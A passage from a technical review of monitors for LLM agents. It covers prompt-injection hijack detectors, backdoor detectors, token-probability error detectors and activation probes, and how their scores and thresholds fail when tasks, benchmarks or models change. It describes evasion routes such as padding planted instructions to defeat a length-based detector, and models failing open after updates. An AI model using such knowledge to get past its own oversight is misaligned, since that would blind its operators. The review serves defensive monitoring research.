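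The check covered only tool names, argument hashes and the length of what the tools returned, so it doesn't show that metadata in general is independent of the model. The length, timing and entropy of the model's own output depend on the model more directly, and Zavrak's detector didn't use them.

### How a detector can memorise tasks

Zavrak also divided the runs at random, so that the same task could appear in both training and testing. The scores below are for one type of neural network. (The 0.917 above came from another type, which did slightly better on text.)

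| What the detector used | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Text embeddings | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The random split raised the metadata score by 0.258, because tool names often reveal the task and some tasks had a much larger share of attacked runs than others. Fu and colleagues wrote one set of false arguments and one false result for each tool, then combined them in every possible way. A task with n tools has 2n places to attack. Each can be attacked or left alone, and at least one must be attacked, so the task has up to

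2²ⁿ − 1

attacked versions. That is 3 for one tool and 63 for three. But each task had at most eight harmless runs, one from each model. Two hypothetical tasks show the effect:

| Task | Tools | Harmless runs | Attacked runs | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a calendar | 1 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| Find a paper, save it and email it | 3 | 8 | 63 | 89% |

A detector could use the tool names to identify the task, then score each run by the share of that task's runs that were attacked. There are 66 × 16 = 1,056 pairs of one attacked and one harmless run. The attacked run scores higher in 504 pairs, the two tie in 528, and the harmless run scores higher in 24. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (504 + 264) / 1,056 = 0.73.

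This detector has learned nothing about attacks and can't distinguish an attacked calendar check from a harmless one. On a third task with unfamiliar tools, it would have to give every run the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. With 80 tasks and more varied shares, the same method could work even better.

Testing on new tasks removes this shortcut but not all the others. A detector could learn that runs with more tools are attacked more often, which would also be true of the benchmark's other tasks. The false arguments and results also recur across tasks, because Fu and colleagues wrote only 58 of them for all 29 tools, so an embedding detector's training data may have included the same false text as its test. Both 0.640 and 0.917 may therefore somewhat overestimate performance on new attacks.

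### When the label is almost a feature

Pathak and colleagues reported much higher figures for agents that go wrong without an attacker. They recorded the runs of two assistants, one for stock market questions and one for research and writing, and calculated 16 features of each run. Their best supervised classifier correctly classified 98% of the stock market runs and 95% of the writing runs. The best one-class monitor reached 96% and 90%. For comparison, calling every stock market run anomalous would have been right 62% of the time.

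The result is less impressive given how the runs were labeled. A run counted as anomalous if it left the path that an expert expected, logged an error, or called any agent or tool more than once. The total number of steps and the number of distinct steps were among the most important features. A run with seven steps, only five of them distinct, must have repeated a step, so it is anomalous by definition.

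About 51% of the stock market anomalies included a repeated call. If the two step counts cover the same calls as the label does, a rule that compares them would catch all of these anomalies with no false alarms and no machine learning, and would classify about 70% of all runs correctly. The classifier must have learned more than this rule to reach 98%.

The definition would also be much too strict for many agents. A coding agent that reads three files calls the same tool three times. *TraceLab*'s log has 11 tool calls per request, so nearly all the work in it would probably count as anomalous.

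The classifier missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the test set, and the one-class monitor missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short and to take a wrong path without repeating a call or logging an error. Operators need the most help with failures like these, because the log contains no other sign of them.

The test runs also closely resembled the training runs. Pathak and colleagues ran each of 525 stock market questions nine times, using three models and three versions of the instructions. If they split the runs at random, with 70% for training, the classifier had almost certainly trained on another run of the same question as any given test run. The chance that all eight other runs fell outside the training set is 0.3⁸, or less than one in 10,000. All three models appeared in both training and testing, and the features included information about the model. The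 98% therefore doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a fourth model.

The published numbers also contain a small error. The paper gives the stock market total as 4,275 runs, but its class counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725, which is also 525 × 9. The published accuracy fits the larger total, so 4,275 is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

### Moving a detector to another benchmark

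*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests whether detectors trained on one collection of runs work on another. Both collections contain prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. An agent that follows the instructions has been hijacked.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built the first collection, described in *AgentDrift*, by having a language model write 12,536 runs. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on 8,775 of these for tests within the collection, and on 10,656 for the transfer test. Run length reveals little here, since attacked runs averaged 5.93 steps and harmless ones 5.44. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a different shortcut in their own data. They looked up each test run's user, company and contacts in the training data and guessed the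 category in which these appeared most often. This was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common category. In a separate test, Abbasi and colleagues made sure that no identity appeared in both the training and test data, and their detectors did about as well as before.

The second collection, AgentDojo, consists of recorded runs by five commercial models, of which Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless ones. The table gives AUROC for the detectors they trained:

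| What the detector used | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements of behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The ten measurements and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The ten measurements and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Text embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
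| Words in each step | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The ten measurements include the number of steps, immediate repeats, the length of tool results and the number of calls to tools with names like "send" or "delete". After training on AgentDrift, none of the detectors ranked AgentDojo's runs better than chance. At the threshold set in training, the detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The last column shows that the same kinds of information can work on AgentDojo if the detector is trained on runs from AgentDojo itself.

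No detector in the transfer test used tool counts alone. Abbasi and colleagues tested such a model only within AgentDrift, where its AUROC was 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on new tasks. Unlike Zavrak's detector, it did no worse on new tasks, because AgentDrift's tasks within a domain such as banking all share one set of tools, so tool names don't reveal the task. On AgentDojo, the model would have given about 70% of the runs the same score, because they contain no tool that also occurs in AgentDrift.

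Part of the failure comes from the length of tool results. Hijacked runs had shorter results on average in AgentDrift, apparently because of how the language model wrote them, but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo. An attacker can also change the length. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the tool-count detector caught 3% of hijacked AgentDrift runs, down from 77%. They didn't test whether agents would still obey the longer text.

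New tools can also make a threshold unreliable, even if nothing else changes. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in AgentDrift's test runs from the detector that uses tool order, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Its training data had contained no unknown tools, and it treated them as suspicious. Hiding some tool names during training mostly prevented the rise in false alarms.

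The two detectors that read text didn't transfer either, so the problem isn't specific to metadata. They had learned phrases typical of one collection. An existing monitor uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues didn't train it on either collection, and it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo.

The transfer test changed the tools, tasks, attacks, models and definition of a successful attack at once. It can't show which change made the monitor perform worse, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of replacing the model.

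### What a high score on familiar data is worth

A high score on familiar data shows that the measurements contain information about the labels in runs of that kind. This may be enough for an operator whose agent does the same few jobs every day with the same model and tools. A detector that has learned which tools each job normally needs can then flag an unexpected call. But with Zavrak's random split, detectors could also raise their scores by learning what share of each task's runs was attacked. That share came from how Fu and colleagues built the benchmark, and it will be different in an operator's traffic.

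A high AUROC can also go with a large number of false alarms. If a share π of all runs are hijacked, the share of alarms that are real is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Abbasi and colleagues' detector with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a true-positive rate of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of runs are hijacked, this gives 0.0154 / (0.0154 + 0.1882), or 7.6%, which means about 12 false alarms for every real one. The number also depends on the harmless runs. This detector flagged 12% of the ordinary ones but 39% of those that Pinjari and Saint-Germain had designed to look like attacks, such as a legitimate request to transfer money.

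Zavrak, Pathak and colleagues, and Abbasi and colleagues all tested their detectors on runs from several models, but none of them changed the model while keeping everything else the same. Their scores therefore don't show whether a monitor that works today would still work after a model update. Researchers can test that only by moving an unchanged monitor from one model to another.

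## Does a monitor built on one model work on another?

A monitor built on one model usually doesn't work on another until someone refits it. In the most direct test so far, a monitor fitted on one small open model did no better than chance on another and raised alarms on three quarters of the second model's normal runs. Some other detectors keep part of their accuracy when the model is replaced, but mostly in tests that kept the questions, the tools or even the length of the answers the same.

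### A monitor that predicts the next step

Dubey's one-class monitor for agents flags runs whose steps are hard to predict from earlier ones. Its basic form takes 43 numbers at every step. Of these, 32 are computed from three-letter sequences in the text, and four summarize token surprisal, which measures how improbable the model's chosen tokens were. The rest describe the action's type, the length of the output, the response time and whether there was an error. The released version leaves out response time because it depends on the machine.

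The monitor then works as follows:

1. For each group, a network with fixed random connections keeps a running summary of the steps so far. A linear formula, fitted on normal runs, uses this summary to predict the next step's measurements.
2. When the next step arrives, the monitor divides each prediction error by its typical size on normal runs, squares it and keeps the largest. The average of this number over several random networks is the step's surprise.
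3. The monitor converts the surprise into a distance from normal, z, and updates a running total in the same way as Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector, with κ as the allowance:

 S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − κ).

4. The score is the largest of the three groups' totals. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that only a chosen share of normal runs, such as 5%, ever reach.

Fitting takes 1.7 seconds because only the linear formula has to be learned. When Dubey removed token surprisal from four sets of runs, AUROC changed by 0.000.

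### From Qwen to Llama

Dubey fitted the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and applied it to runs by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both models had the same tasks, tools and plan of artificial failures, such as loops, chains of tool errors and corrupted documents. The monitor's AUROC on Llama was 0.527, and it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After refitting on Llama's own runs, its AUROC was 0.885, so Llama's failures were detectable.

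The monitor needed a new baseline because, at an AUROC of 0.527, failed runs hardly scored higher than healthy ones. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms but wouldn't have helped the monitor tell the two apart.

Dubey doesn't isolate the cause, but adding up surprise over a run could produce this result. Suppose that κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.5. On the old model, every normal step has z = 0, and a failure raises z by 2 for two steps. The new model's normal steps all have z = 1, simply because it writes differently, and failures again add 2. The final scores are:

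| Run | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 20 steps | 0 | 10 |
| Failed, 8 steps | 3 | 8 |

On the new model, both runs raise alarms, and the normal run scores higher because it is longer. Every step has shifted by the same amount, so the shift adds up to more over a longer run. A change that would only make the threshold wrong in a simpler monitor can therefore also make this one rank runs in the wrong order.

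The experiment is good evidence because little changed apart from the model. But it tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of small models, and it measured whether agents went wrong at their tasks, not whether they did harm.

### A smaller model and a commercial one

Dubey also moved the monitor from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version, where it again performed at about chance. This result is harder to interpret because refitting raised AUROC only to 0.556. The old baseline may not have suited the smaller model, or this monitor may be bad at detecting the smaller model's failures. Those failures were at least partly detectable, since a simpler monitor that flags unusual changes from one step to the next scored 0.665 on what appear to be the same runs.

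Refitting worked better on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, where AUROC was 0.794. But the refitted monitor caught only 38% of Gemini's failures, compared with 57% of Qwen's at the same false-alarm target. Half of Gemini's failed runs ended within four steps of the failure, compared with eight for Qwen, so the running total had less time to grow. Among failures with similar time left, the monitor caught 53% of Gemini's and 56% of Qwen's. An operator who recalibrates successfully after a swap may still catch a different share of failures, because the new model's runs may end sooner or later after a failure.

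### A change of temperature

Dubey raised the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, to 0.9 for 30 runs. Dubey introduced no artificial failures, but 11 of the runs failed on their own. Monitors that kept their old calibration distinguished these failures from the other runs no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42.

The kind of failure may explain part of this. In seven of the 11 runs the agent silently gave up, which leaves little for a monitor of this kind to detect. The false alarms are more worrying. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs, though that figure is uncertain because there were so few runs. In another comparison at the same temperature, the monitor flagged 6 of 38 healthy runs, or 16%. Still, the model's weights hadn't changed, so an operator who changes only the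 model's settings may also need to check the monitor again.

### Ranking can survive when the alarm doesn't

The monitor did better at ranking runs from other research projects. Dubey applied it unchanged to 1,882 runs from the AFTraj-2K collection, 771 of which had failed. Its AUROC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught.

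The two results are compatible because most failures can score above most healthy runs and still fall below a strict threshold set at the top of the range. In AFTraj-2K, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, so their totals had little time to grow. Only 53 had at least nine steps left after the error. The monitor caught 27 of these (51%), which made up about three quarters of all the failures it caught. The low detection rate seems to come at least as much from runs ending soon after the first error as from a badly placed threshold.

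Another collection, ATBench, labels whole runs as safe or unsafe, a closer measure of harm than task failure. On 604 of its runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe ones. It caught about half of the unsafe runs in which the agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 3.8% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

In both collections, the tasks, tools and agents all changed at once, as they did in Abbasi and colleagues' transfer test. The results show that ranking can still work after a large change of setting, but not how much of the loss in detection came from changing the models.

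### Hidden backdoors in six models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) reports the closest test on commercial models. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes an agent misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Sanna simulated two kinds. In one, malicious examples in the agent's instructions taught it to leak files when a request contained words such as "confidential". In the other, altered tools secretly copied the data they handled.

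The six models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. Each produced about 100 normal runs and 100 with a backdoor. Sanna calculated 51 features from every run, mostly timings, data sizes, tool counts and patterns in the order of actions. The detector is close to a metadata monitor, but it does use some content because one feature counts sensitive keywords.

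Detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model that supplied their training runs and 49.2% of the time on the other five. With equal numbers of normal and backdoored runs, 49.2% is no better than chance, but a detector that flags every run, or none, also scores 50%. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a failed ranking, as in the Qwen-to-Llama test, from a useful ranking with a misplaced threshold. An operator could fix a misplaced threshold much more easily than a failed ranking.

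Timing features varied most between models, while patterns in the order of actions were more stable. Sanna collected the runs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, so some of the variation in timing probably came from servers and networks rather than the models. But in a real deployment, the servers and networks would often change along with the model.

Training one detector on all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, brought accuracy back to 90.6%. This helps an operator who uses several known models at once, but it doesn't solve the problem of a new model, which has no labelled runs yet and whose name was not in the detector's training data.

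### Token probabilities on the same text

Researchers have tested more model swaps with detectors of factual error, which use token probabilities and need no agent. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained two versions of a small neural network, one on probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and the other on probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version's inputs were the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step and five measurements derived from them, such as entropy.

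Neither model wrote the answers in the main test. The researchers took existing answers with labels for factual and reasoning errors, fed them through each model and recorded how probable it found every token. The text was therefore identical on both sides of the swap, and only the probabilities differed. The score is F1 averaged over correct and incorrect answers:

| Source of the probabilities | Detector trained on this model | Detector trained on the other model |
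|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.670 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.627 | 0.540 |

Guessing at random in proportion to the labels scores 0.507. The detector trained on Qwen was therefore almost useless on Llama's probabilities, even though the text, labels and method were the same. F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so a badly placed threshold may have caused part of the loss.

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that every model needs its own detector, which takes minutes to train on one graphics processor. The training method transfers between models much better than a trained detector does. The same method gave F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.67 on eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters.

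### A more favourable result, and what it depends on

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*. They introduced LOS-Net, another network that uses only token probabilities, and reported "strong cross-model generalization". Three of them later helped test it on newer models, with weaker results. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) compared LOS-Net with their own detector, GURI, in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*.

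GURI receives the same probabilities plus an arbitrary code for each likely token. It can therefore distinguish a model whose probability is split between two different dates from one whose probability is split between two ways of writing the same date. Because GURI can also use the codes to learn in training which words tend to go with errors, it is a mixed monitor, while LOS-Net is a pure metadata monitor.

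The researchers trained each detector on answers from one of three open models (Gemma, Llama or Ministral) and tested it on the other two, using the same set of questions. With three sets of questions, this gave 18 transfers. They also included a simple baseline: the mean, lowest or highest probability of the chosen tokens, whichever worked best on validation data from the model under test. These are the average AUROC values:

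| Detector | Trained on the same model | Trained on another model |
|---|---|---|
| LOS-Net | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GURI | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Simple baseline (no training) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

GURI beat the baseline in 17 of the 18 transfers, but LOS-Net did so in only seven. After a model swap, an operator with a detector that used only probabilities would on average have done better to replace it with a plain summary of the new model's probabilities.

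GURI's scores also vary widely around their averages. When Goldshtein and colleagues moved GURI from Llama to Ministral on HotpotQA, one of the question sets, it scored 0.689. In the opposite direction it scored 0.497, and they couldn't explain why.

Several features of the design made the swap easier than it would be in practice. The researchers made every model continue to exactly 100 tokens, even after it had finished answering, so differences in length couldn't affect the detectors. At each step they also rescaled the log-probabilities to have the same mean and spread across the whole vocabulary, which removes some of the differences between models. This requires log-probabilities for the full vocabulary, which commercial vendors don't return. The transfer tests measured only ranking, and the researchers didn't carry a threshold over from one model to another.

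GURI's training gave no benefit when both the model and the questions changed. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 between the two question sets that had no supporting text, about the same as the baseline. When one set supplied supporting text and the other didn't, it averaged 0.51, compared with 0.59 for the baseline. These results apply to a monitor that has to handle a new model and a new use at the same time. An operator's users may well keep asking the same sort of question after a model update, though, so the tests with fixed questions are probably more relevant.

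### The order of an agent's actions

Actions may transfer better than probabilities because the tools and the task restrict what any model can do. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, summarise an agent's runs as a finite-state machine, which is a map of which actions can follow which. The state is simply the last action. If an action followed that state C times in training, and the state occurred N times in total, the estimated probability of the action is

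(C + 1) / (N + A),

where A is the number of different actions. Suppose an agent with five possible actions searched 100 times, then read a file 80 times, searched again 15 times and sent an email five times. The probability of reading a file after a search is 81/105, or 0.77, and its surprise is −log₂ 0.77 = 0.37 bits. Sending an email has a probability of 6/105 and a surprise of 4.1 bits.

A supervised classifier then uses these surprises and other features, including message length, error rates and how often the agent visited each state, to predict whether the run will fail.

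Cho and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all attempted with the same tools. They trained the classifier on one model and tested it on each of the others. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks:

| Tasks | Same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 |
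| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.786 |

This is a much smaller loss than the monitor had between Qwen and Llama. But individual pairs of models ranged from 0.54 to 0.99, and an operator wouldn't know in advance where in that range a swap would fall.

On average, a map built from one model's runs covered 96% to 99% of the steps in another's. But whether a run fits the map predicts failure only about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50). Predicting failure depends on how often the agent takes each path and on the other features, both of which vary more between models.

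Some of the transfer may also come from the tasks, because all four models attempted the same ones and a task that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others. If the actions reveal the task, the classifier could learn which tasks usually end in failure, much as a detector could exploit Zavrak's random split. Testing it on a new model and new tasks together would show how much of the 0.786 depends on this shortcut. Cho and colleagues report only ranking for these swaps, so we don't know what share of good runs would raise an alarm on the new model.

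A detector that reads the text of agents' runs lost even less in one test. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a language model was trained to recognise anomalies, and its F1 score on runs by GPT-OSS 20B was only 0.026 lower when that model's runs were left out of the training data. It flagged 16.0% of the runs, the same share that was labelled anomalous, so its threshold apparently still worked. However, this is evidence about a content monitor, and the detector had trained on runs by five other models rather than one. The labels also came from another AI model.

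### Thresholds on length or entropy alone

No published study seems to have tested whether a safety threshold based only on length, or only on entropy, still works when moved from one current commercial model to another. Sanna's experiment comes closest for commercial models, but it combined 51 features, and the vendors have since released newer versions of most of the models. Restricted access to token probabilities makes the entropy test difficult. The length test would take little effort, since anyone who can send prompts to two models can compare the lengths of their answers.

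Some evidence suggests that length alone can predict harm on several models. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only response length predicted a harm-related outcome better than a probe did on three of four families of open models. But the paper compared them within each family, so the result doesn't show whether a length cut-off chosen for one family would work on another.

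For entropy, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a score for factual errors that they describe as comparable across models "without threshold recalibration". They first collect the entropies of all tokens in a model's correct answers. F(z) is the share of those tokens with entropy no higher than z. The score of a new answer is

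√[F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy)].

If the mean entropy is higher than that of 70% of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than that of 99%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99) = 0.83. Using percentiles puts a model with generally high entropy on the same scale as one with low entropy.

The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers built a new F for every combination of ten models and eight sets of questions. Building a new F recalibrates the monitor, even if the threshold stays the same. On GPT-4o-mini, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, measured on the same answers used to build F. AUROC measures how well the score ranks answers, so these results don't show that a fixed threshold would flag the same share of correct answers from two models.

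A threshold set on one model could produce more false alarms on a replacement that writes longer answers. If an answer has m tokens with independent entropies drawn from the reference distribution, the expected value of F at the highest entropy is m / (m + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100. The highest entropy therefore raises the score of a long answer even when every token is normal. Villani and colleagues also tested an unsupervised version, which builds F from all answers without checking which are correct. It performed about as well, so rebuilding the baseline for a new model may not require new labels.

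### Results of the transfer tests

Scores in brackets are for a monitor whose training or fitting included the model under test. A dash means the result has no such score.

| Monitor | Outcome | Swap | Ranking (AUROC) | Result at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey: surprise at each step | Artificial agent failures | Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.527 (0.885) | Alarms on 75% of healthy runs |
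| Dubey: same monitor | Artificial agent failures | Qwen2.5 7B to 3B | About 0.5 (0.556) | – |
| Dubey: same monitor | Agent failures | To AFTraj-2K, with other agents and tasks | 0.745 | Caught 4.8% at a 5% false-alarm target |
| Dubey: same monitor | Unsafe runs | To ATBench, with other agents and tasks | 0.779 | Caught 31% |
| Sanna: 51 features of a run | Simulated backdoors | Between six models | – | Accuracy 49.2% (92.7%) |
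| Shapiro and colleagues: token probabilities | Factual and reasoning errors | Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen 2.5 7B | – | F1 0.540 (0.627) |
| Shapiro and colleagues: token probabilities | Factual and reasoning errors | Qwen 2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | – | F1 0.51 (0.670) |
| LOS-Net, tested by Goldshtein and colleagues: token probabilities | Wrong answers | Between three open models | 0.57 (0.74) | – |
| GURI, by Goldshtein and colleagues: probabilities and token codes | Wrong answers | Between three open models | 0.69 (0.80) | – |
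| Cho and colleagues: order of actions and other features | Task failure | Between four commercial models | 0.786 (0.877) | – |
| *OpenClawBench*: text of the run | Anomalies in agent runs | Five models to GPT-OSS 20B | – | F1 lower by 0.026; flagged 16.0%, the same as the labelled share |

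## Why does an old threshold mean something different on a new model?

A threshold has a known false-positive rate only because the operator counted how many of one model's harmless outputs scored above it. Replacing the model can make that count useless in three ways. All the scores may shift or spread out, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place. Unsafe and harmless outputs may get more similar scores, so that no threshold separates them well. The order of the scores may also reverse, with unsafe outputs scoring lower than harmless ones.

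### The three failures in numbers

Suppose the scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of unsafe outputs follow another with a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation. The operator sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of harmless outputs exceed. With Φ again as the cumulative normal distribution, the monitor has

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.326) = 1%,

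true-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.326 − 2.5) = 57%,

AUROC = Φ(2.5 / √2) = 0.96.

The operator then replaces the model and keeps the threshold. Here are five changes that the new model might bring:

| Change in the scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 37% | 0.96 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| All become 1.3 times as large | 3.7% | 76% | 0.96 |
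| Unsafe mean falls to 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |
| Unsafe mean falls to −1 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.24 |

If every score falls by 0.5, the monitor misses many more unsafe outputs, but AUROC stays the same because the ranking of outputs doesn't change. The operator can restore the monitor's original performance by lowering the threshold by the same 0.5, to 1.826.

A new threshold helps much less if the unsafe mean falls to 1. To catch 57% of unsafe outputs again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.83 and accept false alarms on 20% of harmless outputs. If the unsafe mean falls to −1, every possible threshold does worse than flagging outputs at random. Flagging low scores would work, but only if the operator knew the order had reversed. In both cases, the false-positive rate at the old threshold is still 1%, so the operator can't detect either problem from harmless outputs alone.

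Strict thresholds are more sensitive to shifts because a bell curve thins quickly towards its end. If all scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations, a threshold set for 1% false positives flags 3.4 times as many harmless outputs as intended, while one set for 5% flags 2.5 times as many as intended.

### Faster and more confident models

Response time is the easiest example. Suppose a model takes half a second to start and then writes 50 tokens a second. A 400-token answer takes 0.5 + 400/50 = 8.5 seconds. If the replacement starts just as quickly but writes 120 tokens a second, the same answer takes 0.5 + 400/120, or about 3.8 seconds.

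A monitor that flags answers slower than 8 seconds would raise an alarm on the first model and stay silent on the second. In effect, the 8-second threshold used to flag answers of more than 375 tokens, and now it flags only those of more than 900. If nothing but speed has changed, the operator can calculate the right threshold for the new model:

new threshold = 0.5 + (8 − 0.5) × 50/120 = 3.6 seconds.

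An entropy threshold can have a similar problem. Suppose the mean entropy of harmless answers averages 0.50 bits with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the monitor flags anything more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, or 0.733 bits. If the new model is more confident and every entropy is 40% lower, harmless answers average 0.30 bits with a standard deviation of 0.06. The old threshold is now more than seven standard deviations above average, so the monitor almost never raises an alarm.

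Another operator might also have flagged unusually low entropy, below 0.267 bits. After the same model change, that monitor would flag 29% of harmless answers instead of 2%, so it would fail closed while the other monitor fails open.

### Sixteen updates under an unchanged probe

The closest measurement of this problem is in Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). They studied activation probes rather than metadata monitors, and the probes judged whether prompts, not answers, were harmful.

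The researchers trained each probe on one model's activations from 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with an updated version of the same size, kept the probe and threshold, and scored the same test prompts again. They repeated this with five versions of each probe and 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

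They did this for 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used two sets of prompts for two of the updates, which makes 18 cases. Shire and Kim say a probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls by half or more.

| Updates | Failed closed | Failed open | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven updates of base models, mostly to their chat versions (9 cases) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
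| Nine other updates, mostly from one chat model to the next (9 cases) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases. The largest rise in false positives came with the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its first chat version. Detection also improved, as it did in all ten cases that failed closed. The only case that failed open came with the next chat version, where the probe went from catching about three quarters of harmful prompts to about a third.

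| Update | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC | True-positive rate expected from bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat v0.1 | 1.01% to 15.12% | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.36 to 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, chat v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% to about 0.06% | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 0.70 to 0.33 |

The last column is a rough check and isn't from the study. It assumes two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the AUROC before the update, and moves only the threshold to match the measured false-positive rates. The results are within about 0.04 of the measured values. So a misplaced threshold can account for nearly all of the change in detection, even though the ranking hardly changed.

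At a false alarm rate of 15.12%, a service would get about 1,500 false alarms per 10,000 harmless requests, up from about 100. Its operators would notice that quickly. They would be less likely to notice the update that halved detection, because it also made false alarms rarer.

The table doesn't show that updates of base models are riskier than later updates. In the first group, Shire and Kim gave the models plain prompts, even after an update to a chat model. In the second, they used each chat model's own format. They also chose the second group's updates by a rule they had fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first group. *The base case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim cite, did find that updates of base models moved thresholds more than updates of models that had already been trained further.

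The direction of failure is also hard to predict. The main analysis averaged activations over the user's whole message. When the researchers instead used only the last position of the formatted prompt and reselected the best layer, two updates in the second group that had not previously failed open did so. A single fail-open case in the main results is therefore weak evidence of how common such cases are.

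### Why an update moves a probe's scores

A linear probe calculates its score as

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z values are standardised activations and the weights w and the constant b come from training. If an update adds the same amounts d₁, d₂ and so on to the activations of every prompt, then every score changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …. A large change in activations can cancel out in this sum and leave the scores alone. A smaller change in the wrong direction can push many harmless prompts over the threshold.

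To see which kinds of training do this, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset meant for safety training. The safety data pushed the false-positive rate 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target as Alpaca did, on a logarithmic scale. It moved the activations of harmless prompts slightly towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, but the average movement was almost perpendicular to the direction that the probe measures, with a cosine of about 0.04.

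The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps, when the worst layer's false-positive rate reached 21 times its target. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could easily differ in another. But they suggest that training a model to be safer can make its safety monitor less reliable.

### Predicting the damage from two numbers

Shire and Kim also tested whether a shift and a stretch are enough to explain the new false-positive rates. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. Their formula converts each old score x into an estimated new one:

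x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀.

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of converted scores that reach the old threshold. The formula uses the actual old scores and requires only that their distribution keep its shape, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

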